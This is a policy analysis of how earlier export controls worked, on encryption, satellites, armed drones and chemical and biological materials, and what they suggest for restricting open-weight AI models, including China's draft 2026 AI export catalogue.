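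The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until it is translated into object code. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The court rejected the argument that speech loses its protection because it also has a practical function.

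The judges also objected to the licensing system because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and an applicant could not appeal to a court. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, a government that requires a licence to speak must decide within a short, fixed period, allow prompt judicial review and bear the burden of proof.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that Bernstein amended his complaint in 2002 to challenge the new rules too, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in 2000 on a challenge to the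 same controls by the law professor Peter Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the controls were valid.

These cases only partly support a developer who wants to publish model weights. Nobody writes weights for people to read, so comparing them with equations is a weaker argument. The procedural objections apply more easily to weights, but a licensing law could answer two of them with a short deadline and prompt judicial review.

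### Why the United States gave way

For several years, the US government tried to allow stronger encryption in return for a way to read it. In 1993 it promoted a standard with 80-bit keys and built-in government access, but few people used it. In 1996 it gave the Commerce Department control of most encryption exports. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems for recovering the keys. In September 1998 it made 56-bit products easier to export in general, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

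Later that year, American negotiators won an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries then coordinated their export controls. Members agreed to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. However, each country applies the shared control list at its own discretion. Reports about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, then persuaded many Europeans that they needed protection from American spying, and European policy moved away from Washington's.

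Pressure was also growing at home, where a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees by September 1999. That month, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products, whatever the key length, after a single government review. In June the European Union announced that it was ending controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States adopted similar rules in July.

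Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that governments could not ignore. Open-source software was another cause, because the government had much less power over volunteers in many countries who improved each other's code than over companies that sold finished products. If an American published an operating system without encryption, a foreign programmer could add it.

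### Did the controls fail?

Critics of national encryption controls usually point to foreign substitutes. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The survey also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. It updated an earlier survey using requests on mailing lists, trade publications and web searches.

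The debate over American export controls prompted George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, according to Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar's *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the university's survey. The survey notes that the findings went to Congress and arguably contributed to the change in policy.

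A count of products is weak evidence that buyers had good substitutes. Trusted Information Systems, the company behind the earlier survey, had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10% of the products. The National Research Council's committee had already examined brochures and manuals the company collected, and found serious weaknesses from these alone, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the quality to be comparable. Their survey did not update the count of American products, so the growth abroad does not show that foreign companies were gaining ground.

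The German company Brokat is better evidence of displacement. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of how it grew from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years. It won its first customers by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and later took half of Europe's internet-banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies lost sales of banking software because of a restriction on one component.

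The argument that the controls worked is based on ordinary products. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. People abroad could download separate encryption programs, but most used whatever came with their browser or email program. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. It added that encryption was not widely used in the United States either, so adoption was probably slow partly because few people cared about security.

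Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls on encryption, say that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time few civilians wanted encryption, so the controls may explain only part of that success. Civilian demand was higher in the 1990s, and the controls then probably delayed strong encryption by years for an ordinary browser user but hardly at all for a programmer who knew about PGP. They did not delay major powers, because those countries designed their own encryption.

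The NSA still benefited when the average person did not bother with encryption, even if some important targets did. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and encrypted messages stood out because most people sent theirs unprotected. If millions of people had used even 40-bit encryption, this sorting would have been much harder.

A government that fears a man-made pandemic needs almost the opposite result. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, five of whom meant harm, controls like those on encryption would mostly have delayed the other 9,995. They might have delayed an attacker who used only what was easy to find, but not one willing to spend an afternoon looking for an alternative.

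The controls also hurt defenders. The National Research Council heard of a break-in at a multinational company's customer-support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the office was Chinese-owned, so export rules had made it hard for the company to install encryption there. Another company removed all the cryptographic features from a product, even though the rules exempted the ones for checking users' identities.

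### Security flaws fifteen years later

Export-grade encryption remained in use long after companies had stopped needing it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, whose discovery Censys' *The FREAK Attack* credits to Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and his colleagues. Many websites still accepted 512-bit public keys, the longest that the 1990s rules had allowed in easily exportable software. (Public keys need many more bits than the kind of key described above to be equally strong.) An attacker between a browser and a website could make them use one of these weak keys, break it and read the traffic.

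Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK. Breaking the export-grade key used in the attack took about seven hours, according to the technology news site LWN. Two months later, researchers found Logjam, a similar flaw in another type of export-grade key. The security news site Threatpost later reported that only about 1% of servers still supported that type.

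FREAK is a warning against requiring companies to weaken a product's security for foreign customers, because the weakness can spread to everyone and outlast the law. It is less relevant to a model trained without dangerous biological data, because the model's users lose some knowledge but do not become easier to attack.

### The trouble with defining intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling surveillance technology to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered systems that create, deliver or direct such software, as well as the technology for developing it.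 They did not cover the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop did not need a licence.

Security researchers objected that the rule also described their work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the details to the software's maker in another country. Companies also hire specialists to attack their networks to find weaknesses. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, critics warned that a multinational might need a licence to discuss a flaw in its product with its own foreign staff. The department received more than 260 comments and withdrew the proposal for revision.

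The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted technology shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the description of the controlled tools. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The European Union had applied the original controls from the end of 2014, but a licence requirement only stops a sale if officials refuse the licence. Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the best-known sellers of surveillance software, a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the following year.

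A rule on AI models that can help design a dangerous virus would face the same problem of definition. Vaccine developers need to predict how a virus might change, just as security researchers need to know how an attack works. The Wassenaar members eventually solved part of the problem by exempting particular activities. A similar exemption in biology would require vetting to decide who counts as a vaccine developer, and small laboratories and newcomers find that kind of vetting difficult.

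### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories separately produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to learn whether it could cause a pandemic and which changes in the virus health officials should watch for. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

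In December 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to compel the journals, but the US government had funded both projects, and the journals held the papers back. Officials wanted to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but had no system for doing so. Export law was also an obstacle, because the US exemption for published information might not cover details sent only to selected scientists abroad.

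Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

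The Dutch government also told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under the European Union's dual-use rules. He thought the exemption for basic scientific research covered it, but applied for a licence under protest. The government granted the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, and that the exemptions for basic research and public information did not apply. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to submit such a paper.

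The dispute held up the full details for about six months after the board's first recommendation, but Fouchier had already described his central finding at a conference in September 2011. The Dutch government could have withheld his method by refusing the licence, but it had no control over Kawaoka's paper, which reported a similar result reached by another route. During the delay, no one established a lasting way to share sensitive details with only the people who needed them, so the choice was again between publishing everything and withholding it from nearly everyone.

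### Which AI models resemble PGP?

The National Research Council's committee observed that governments could control encryption hardware much as they controlled traditional weapons, but that software could leave the country on a floppy disk or over a telephone line. The weights of a large AI model can spread as easily as the encryption program PGP. However, PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while a model as large as Kimi K3 needs specialised processors whose sale or rental a government can restrict.

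Training a leading model requires far more hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could monitor such training because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They work at an institute that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, but their point about chips does not depend on that aim.

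Small AI models are harder to restrict than large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that models able to run on consumer hardware are much harder to detect. Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Many biological design tools are also small enough to run on consumer hardware, as the encryption program PGP was.

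A government has the most influence over these tools, as over the bird-flu papers, before they are first published. The US government began investigating Zimmermann after people had copied PGP, and convicting him would not have removed those copies. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* expects open models to spread despite export controls, as PGP did. It proposes instead matching each model's release to its risks, much like the tiered access proposed for biological tools.

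Officials can act that early only if they know the work exists. The US government had an advantage with the bird-flu papers because it had paid for the research, as governments often do for biological tools. A company that trains a model with its own money has no grant to lose, so the government would need a law requiring it to report the model before publication. In the United States, that law might have to survive the objections Bernstein raised.

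## How did controls on dual-use goods work out?

The encryption program PGP could leave the United States over a telephone line, but someone has to build and ship a satellite, a drone or a drum of chemicals, so officials have more chances to stop it and researchers can count what got through. The controls on these physical goods differ in how many countries take part. The United States alone treated all commercial satellites as munitions, 35 states share limits that cover large drones, and more than 40 countries coordinate export licences for materials that could go into chemical or biological weapons.

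### Commercial satellites

In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while launching Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. After an insurance broker demanded an explanation, the Chinese launch company asked engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms to review its investigation. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real cause, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Members of Congress blamed the recent decision to move commercial satellites to the more lenient dual-use list. A law returned the satellites to the munitions list in March 1999, so exporters again needed licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover weapons.

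Chinese satellite operators bought from Europe instead. SpaceNews reported that a Hong Kong company ordered Apstar 7 from Thales Alenia Space for €128.5 million, to replace a satellite that Loral had built in California. Thales promised that Apstar 7 would be "ITAR-free", with no American parts, so it could fly on a Long March rocket. In *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, on Space.com, Thales officials put the extra cost of getting around the American rules at about 6%, or roughly €7 million for a satellite at Apstar 7's price.

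The law may have done more to keep American engineers away from Chinese rockets. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, not the satellite. It recommends research into how much the rules slowed China's progress in space, which the official studies of American competitiveness did not measure.

Those studies concentrated on the cost to American manufacturers, and even the Air Force Research Laboratory's own figures vary with what one counts.

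| US share of the world market | Before the change | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% |

Europe's share of all commercial communications satellites rose from 9% to 23% over the same period. Other estimates of the American decline are larger. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%, and Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70% to under 30% by 2008. The fall was smallest for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth. The Air Force Research Laboratory considers these the best guide to competitiveness because they require so much money and technology. The American share of all satellites had been unusually high in the late 1990s, when American companies built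 most of the satellites for several large low-orbit networks.

Hoffner doubts that ITAR-free satellites caused much of the decline. He considers the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession a key cause, and notes that half a million people in American telecommunications lost their jobs within two years. Industry figures record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005, so these satellites cannot explain why the American share of revenue had already dropped to 52% in 1999–2001. By 2013 that share had climbed to 69% under the same rules. Hoffner accepts that it might have been higher without them, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with claims that the rules crippled the industry.

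Companies did lose some sales. Companies surveyed by the Air Force Research Laboratory estimated that they lost $2.35 billion from 2003 to 2006, which Hoffner calculated was about 17% of American foreign space sales. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications in those years, and companies blamed most of the losses on long waits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) put losses from 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. Both estimates come from companies that stood to gain from looser rules. One company in the second survey refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it found the rules too hard to decipher, so controls can also stop sales that they may not cover.

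The US government eventually agreed that the policy had failed. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating commercial satellites as munitions did not protect national security, because buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. The policy also reduced what the government knew about other countries' space programmes, since foreign manufacturers avoided American parts. Some of the effort was misdirected. The law required physical security for a table in Russia even after the satellite on it had left, but did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

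The departments wanted to keep some controls. They warned that even ordinary commercial satellites could give an inexperienced country basic military communications, imaging and jamming. In November 2014 most commercial satellites moved back to the dual-use list, which made trade with allies easier. Exports to China, the country that had prompted the law, remained banned.

The European substitutes were less independent of American parts than advertised. Hoffner writes that a State Department investigation found such parts in the Spacebus 4000, Thales's most profitable ITAR-free model and the one on which Apstar 7 was based. Several American suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 Thales had dropped its ITAR-free range. China still received its satellites, but the United States might have delayed them by enforcing its controls better and withholding components.

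### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, set up in 1987, covers both missiles and uncrewed aircraft. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* explains that the regime's founders included uncrewed aircraft because they expected these aircraft to become another way to deliver weapons. The strictest limits apply to Category I systems, which can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of these systems, and they decide case by case on smaller ones. The regime is voluntary, so a member that ignores the limits does not violate a treaty.

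The large American Reaper drone falls into Category I, but the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 does not, because it carries only about 150 kilograms. Turkey can therefore sell the TB2 widely while remaining a member of the regime, which China has not joined.

The United States sold few armed drones, even to friendly governments. France was its only customer in the period covered by a University of Pennsylvania and Texas A&M University study, according to ThePrint. China became a major exporter after 2011, according to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), which covers the same study. Turkey then overtook China.

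The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 633 transfers of military drones of all kinds between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018 onwards, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. These shares leave out other exporters, such as Iran, which has supplied attack drones to Russia, Hezbollah and the Houthis. By March 2025, 48 states were operating the larger, reusable kind of armed drone, according to Cole's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025) reports that Turkey had supplied 23 countries with drones of this kind.

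American restraint probably delayed some buyers of armed drones while the United States and Israel still dominated the market. Once China and Turkey were selling, a government that the United States had turned down could usually find another supplier. The Pennsylvania and Texas A&M study found that after China entered the market, non-democracies were more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones. Attributing this difference to China would also require knowing how large it was before.

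CNAS goes further and blames American adherence to the regime for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competition. Its own account suggests other causes. The new drones were cheap, Turkey delivered them quickly, and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine attracted buyers. Turkey would probably have found many customers even if the United States had sold Reapers freely. But when countries bought from Turkey instead, the United States lost influence over how they used their drones, because a supplier can threaten to withhold spare parts and ammunition.

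The United States has gradually loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It reinterpreted Category I in July 2020, but CNAS found that it still rarely exported armed drones afterwards. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, the State Department now reviews drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An official said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China. In *Preserve Past Achievements!*, Schörnig (2017) argued for keeping drones within the regime for the time being. At the time, more than 90 states already had military drones, many of them small.

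A payload threshold of 500 kilograms made sense for aircraft that might carry a nuclear warhead, but it did not cover small drones with light guided weapons, which became dangerous for other reasons. Similarly, the computing threshold in the American rule on model weights did not cover biological design tools.

### Chemical and biological materials

In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, including from Western companies. Several governments responded by requiring export licences for such chemicals, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another that did not control the same chemical. Australia proposed that exporting countries compare their controls, and 15 of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June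 1985.

The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment, and since the early 1990s they have also listed pathogens and toxins. Each government writes these lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The group is informal and has no power to punish a member.

Its other main tool is consultation on refused licences. Suppose Germany refuses a licence to export a fermenter to a foreign laboratory because it suspects a weapons programme, and tells the other members. The laboratory then orders a similar machine from a Dutch company. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, the Dutch government consults Germany before approving the sale. It can still approve the sale, but it will know about Germany's concerns, and Dutch companies cannot routinely win the orders that Germany refuses. In the satellite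 case, European manufacturers could win Chinese orders because their governments had never agreed to follow the American rule.

The group's common controls were useful but limited. Iraq continued to use chemical weapons until 1988, three years after the first meeting. In the 1980s, before the group had a list of pathogens, an American culture collection legally sent Iraq samples of dangerous bacteria. A laboratory can keep growing bacteria from one sample, so later controls could not undo those shipments. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Japan had belonged to the group from the start, but the cult bought chemicals inside Japan through front companies and made the sarin there, so export licensing did not stop it.

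Other buyers may have given up or settled for a slower route, so these failures do not show that the controls were useless. The Departments of Defense and State wrote in 2012 that arrangements such as the Australia Group make many American dual-use controls more effective, but did not estimate by how much. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reviewed four export-control regimes, including the Australia Group, and found that they often lacked even the basic information needed to judge whether their actions were working. It also criticised members for reporting refused licences late and incompletely, which weakens the consultation the system depends on.

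Even complete reports would not settle whether the controls worked. A refusal proves that one sale did not take place, but not that the buyer wanted a weapon or failed to get the item elsewhere. Someone who never applies because they expect a refusal leaves no record.

Counting attacks doesn't help much either, because they are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a major attack would happen every 20 years on average without controls, and that controls halve the rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 61% without controls and 78% with them. A quiet decade is therefore likely either way and is only weak evidence that the controls work. Even without controls, there is an 8% chance of 50 quiet years, compared with 29% with them. A government that restricts a biological AI model will find it just as hard to prove that it prevented anything.

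The drawbacks are easier to see. Legitimate laboratories and manufacturers outside the group may wait longer for equipment or not get it at all. Some developing countries have long objected that a club of exporters decides what they may buy for peaceful purposes.

### What carries over to AI?

| | Number of suppliers | Cost of copying | Ease of detection | Need for continuing supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
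| Commercial satellites | A few manufacturers, mainly American and European | Very high | High, because launches are visible | Parts and expertise for each new satellite |
| Armed drones | Few at first, now many | High, because each one must be manufactured | Moderate, lower for small drones | Spare parts, ammunition and training |
| Chemical materials | Many companies | High, because each batch must be produced | Moderate, because large orders leave records | High, because production uses them up |
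| Biological samples | Many laboratories, and nature | Low for a skilled laboratory | Low | Little after the first sample |
| Open-weight models | A few leading developers, but many universities for biological tools | Almost none | High for publication, very low for private use | None for a copy, though large models need specialised processors |

The greatest difference is in how easily the goods can be copied. When the United States stopped supplying China with satellites, the ones already in orbit could not be used to make more, so a restriction could begin late and still affect every later order. Published model weights are more like the bacteria that Iraq obtained, although copying a model is much easier than growing bacteria safely. Recipients can make more of either, so a control has to begin before the first transfer.

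Foreign supply also matters more for models than for physical goods. China needed a European manufacturer to build each satellite and paid a little extra for it. A foreign developer that publishes a model supplies everyone at once, usually for free. The Australia Group can tolerate some leaks because a weapons programme may need tonnes of chemicals, and each further purchase gives officials another chance to notice. Someone who wants an open-weight model needs to obtain it only once, and their download looks like anyone else's.

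The resemblance is much closer for AI hardware. Scher observes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Like satellite parts, chips come from few suppliers, and a developer needs more of them for each larger model. The American parts in Thales's satellites suggest that a foreign competitor may depend on such components for longer than it admits. But controls also give competitors a reason to replace those components. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, 128 organisations said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors to their space products. Limits on AI chips have also pushed Chinese developers towards Huawei.

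Cremean warns that controls modelled on weapons non-proliferation are often impractical when commercial sales also benefit society. Many chemicals on the Australia Group's lists have ordinary industrial uses, but officials can judge each sale by its buyer and quantity. Millions of people may use the same general-purpose AI model for unrelated purposes, and nobody can license each user individually.

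The Australia Group's practice of consulting on refusals could still work wherever people must apply for access, though not for open weights, which anyone can download without applying. If a British host refuses a suspicious applicant for a high-risk biological design tool, it could alert hosts in other countries before they approve the same person. Hosts of unpublished pathogen data could do the same. Sharing refusals would require privacy rules and a way to correct mistakes, since one wrong refusal could otherwise shut a legitimate scientist out everywhere.

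## Can separate national rules add up to a global restriction?

The Australia Group's members agree on their lists, but governments can also adopt similar rules without an agreement. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so if each government stopped its own developers from publishing a certain kind of model, the rest of the world would get much of the benefit of a treaty.

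Countries' restrictions can add up even if their reasons differ. In the earlier example, country A leads, country B could publish a comparable model at month 4, and country C could do so at month 15. If A restricts its model for safety and B's government holds back its own company's model to protect a trade secret, the first publication still moves to month 15. B's motive matters later, because B may lift its rule once the secret is out, whether or not the model is still dangerous.

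The best test of this idea so far is a set of export controls that China proposed in October 2026.

### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published 40 draft additions, covering AI, biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 23 AI entries, of which six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence.

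The most important entry for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and methods for training more efficiently. A developer would need a licence to export these if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the world's top ten.

Accounts of this entry differ. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes it as covering models that were trained on "important data" and have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is a legal category for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. By this account, a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages would be exempt.

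Two law firms read the draft as setting separate tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists training on important data separately from the three thresholds, and the Beijing firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes the thresholds as alternatives. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also says that the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the other tests, which makes sense only if the tests are separate. The ministry's published answers to reporters do not list the thresholds, but the lawyers' reading is probably right because it follows the structure of the draft's annex.

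Under the important-data entry, a developer would not need a licence if the important data was lawfully available to the public. A developer would also be exempt if it took the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material, did not substantially improve research capabilities in the field concerned and could not reappear in the model's answers. The draft proposes a ban for models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

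### What the thresholds would catch

ChinaTalk (2026) points out that 10²⁶ is also the figure in California's law on frontier AI and in the rescinded American rule on model weights. A threshold can evidently spread between countries without a treaty, but its effect varies. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, a fifth of the threshold.

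The parameter test would cover more models than the computing test. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Z.ai planned 3 trillion for its delayed GLM-5.5. Chinese developers often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. As a rough rule, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token of training text. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 30 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁶. The parameter test would cover both versions, although the first needs only about one-eleventh of the calculations that would trigger the computing test. A developer could still avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

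The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It refers to public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency and other qualities, but doesn't specify whose rankings count. ChinaTalk notes that a place in the top ten on a single narrow measure might be enough. A model's ranking also changes as competitors improve. If a dangerous model with 1 trillion parameters slips from eighth place to twelfth, its developer may no longer need a licence, although the model is as dangerous as before. This makes some sense as a way to protect a technological lead, but very little as a way to prevent misuse.

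### Licences, registration and exemptions

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of the answers, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson promises automatic licences for open-source releases. In most cases, a developer that needed a licence to publish weights could apparently export them as soon as it had filed. AI technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper would fall outside the controls. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and APIs, because the ministry does not count hosted access as exporting the model.

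Supplying the same weights to a single foreign cloud company might be harder than publishing them openly. The ministry treats deployment abroad as an export and offers automatic licences for lower-risk arrangements, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). American export law also treats open publication more leniently than a private transfer.

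Colville also said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. A filing requirement at least tells officials about a release before it happens, and its effect on risk depends on what they do next. In the three-country example, automatic approval leaves B's publication at month 4. If B's officials instead took two months to examine each dangerous model and refused one in four, the first publication would come at month 6 in three cases out of four and at month 15 in the other. The average would be 8.25 months, more than twice as long as under automatic approval, even though the thresholds would be the same.

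Since 16 October, companies have had to register with China's commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, even in deals already under way. The requirement applies when they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add further cases. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that registration is separate from licensing and does not mean that the proposed bans already apply. ChinaTalk believes Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

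On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This was six days after the registration requirement began, so it can hardly have delayed them much. However, the Chinese government had an interest in publicising a smooth start, and two successful registrations do not show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

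The proposal may have brought some releases forward. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule because published technology will be exempt. A government that announces a restriction months in advance can therefore lead companies to publish the models it wants to restrict.

The consultation closed on 15 November. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal, although the law firms may have written them some weeks before posting them. Until a final version takes effect, Chinese companies must register their exports but do not need licences under the new entries.

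### Safety, trade secrets or bargaining power?

The commerce ministry says its proposed export controls are meant to ensure safety. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry warned that AI able to write and modify malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained it. Two of the draft's bans fit that aim well, one on powerful AI tools for generating such code and the other on certain techniques for altering pathogens.

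Safety is a poor explanation for the entry on frontier models. Its thresholds don't measure danger, and the easiest licences go to open-source releases, which anonymous users anywhere in the world can obtain. A government worried mainly about terrorists would be more willing to let a known cloud company have the weights than to release them to everyone.

Protecting intellectual property explains the entry better. A Chinese company that publishes its weights usually keeps its training data and code private, and the draft would help keep those methods in China. ChinaTalk interprets the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly as protection of intellectual property. It links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review.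 Under the new catalogue, officials could use export law against a similar sale.

China may also want bargaining power. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has in recent years mainly listed technologies for which other countries depend on China, such as rare earth processing. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. The ministry says the latest revision is routine and not aimed at any country. But it also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the controls can reward friendly governments as well as pressure others.

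A control intended for bargaining is useful only if the government is prepared to lift it in exchange for something, such as access to chips. If China restricted dangerous models for bargaining, other countries would be safer for a while, but a trade deal could suddenly end that protection.

### Who can stop a release?

Two countries may use the same threshold and attach very different rules to it. One may require developers to test a model or report on it, which gives officials information, while the other may let officials forbid publication and so control whether others get the weights.

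California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must publish a report on the model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not approve releases, so a company could publish a worrying assessment when it releases the weights, if its framework allowed the release.

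At the federal level, testing under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary. Export law is weakest against open weights because it exempts published technology.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest Chinese models exceed this threshold but fall short of China's own computing test. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to models with open weights.

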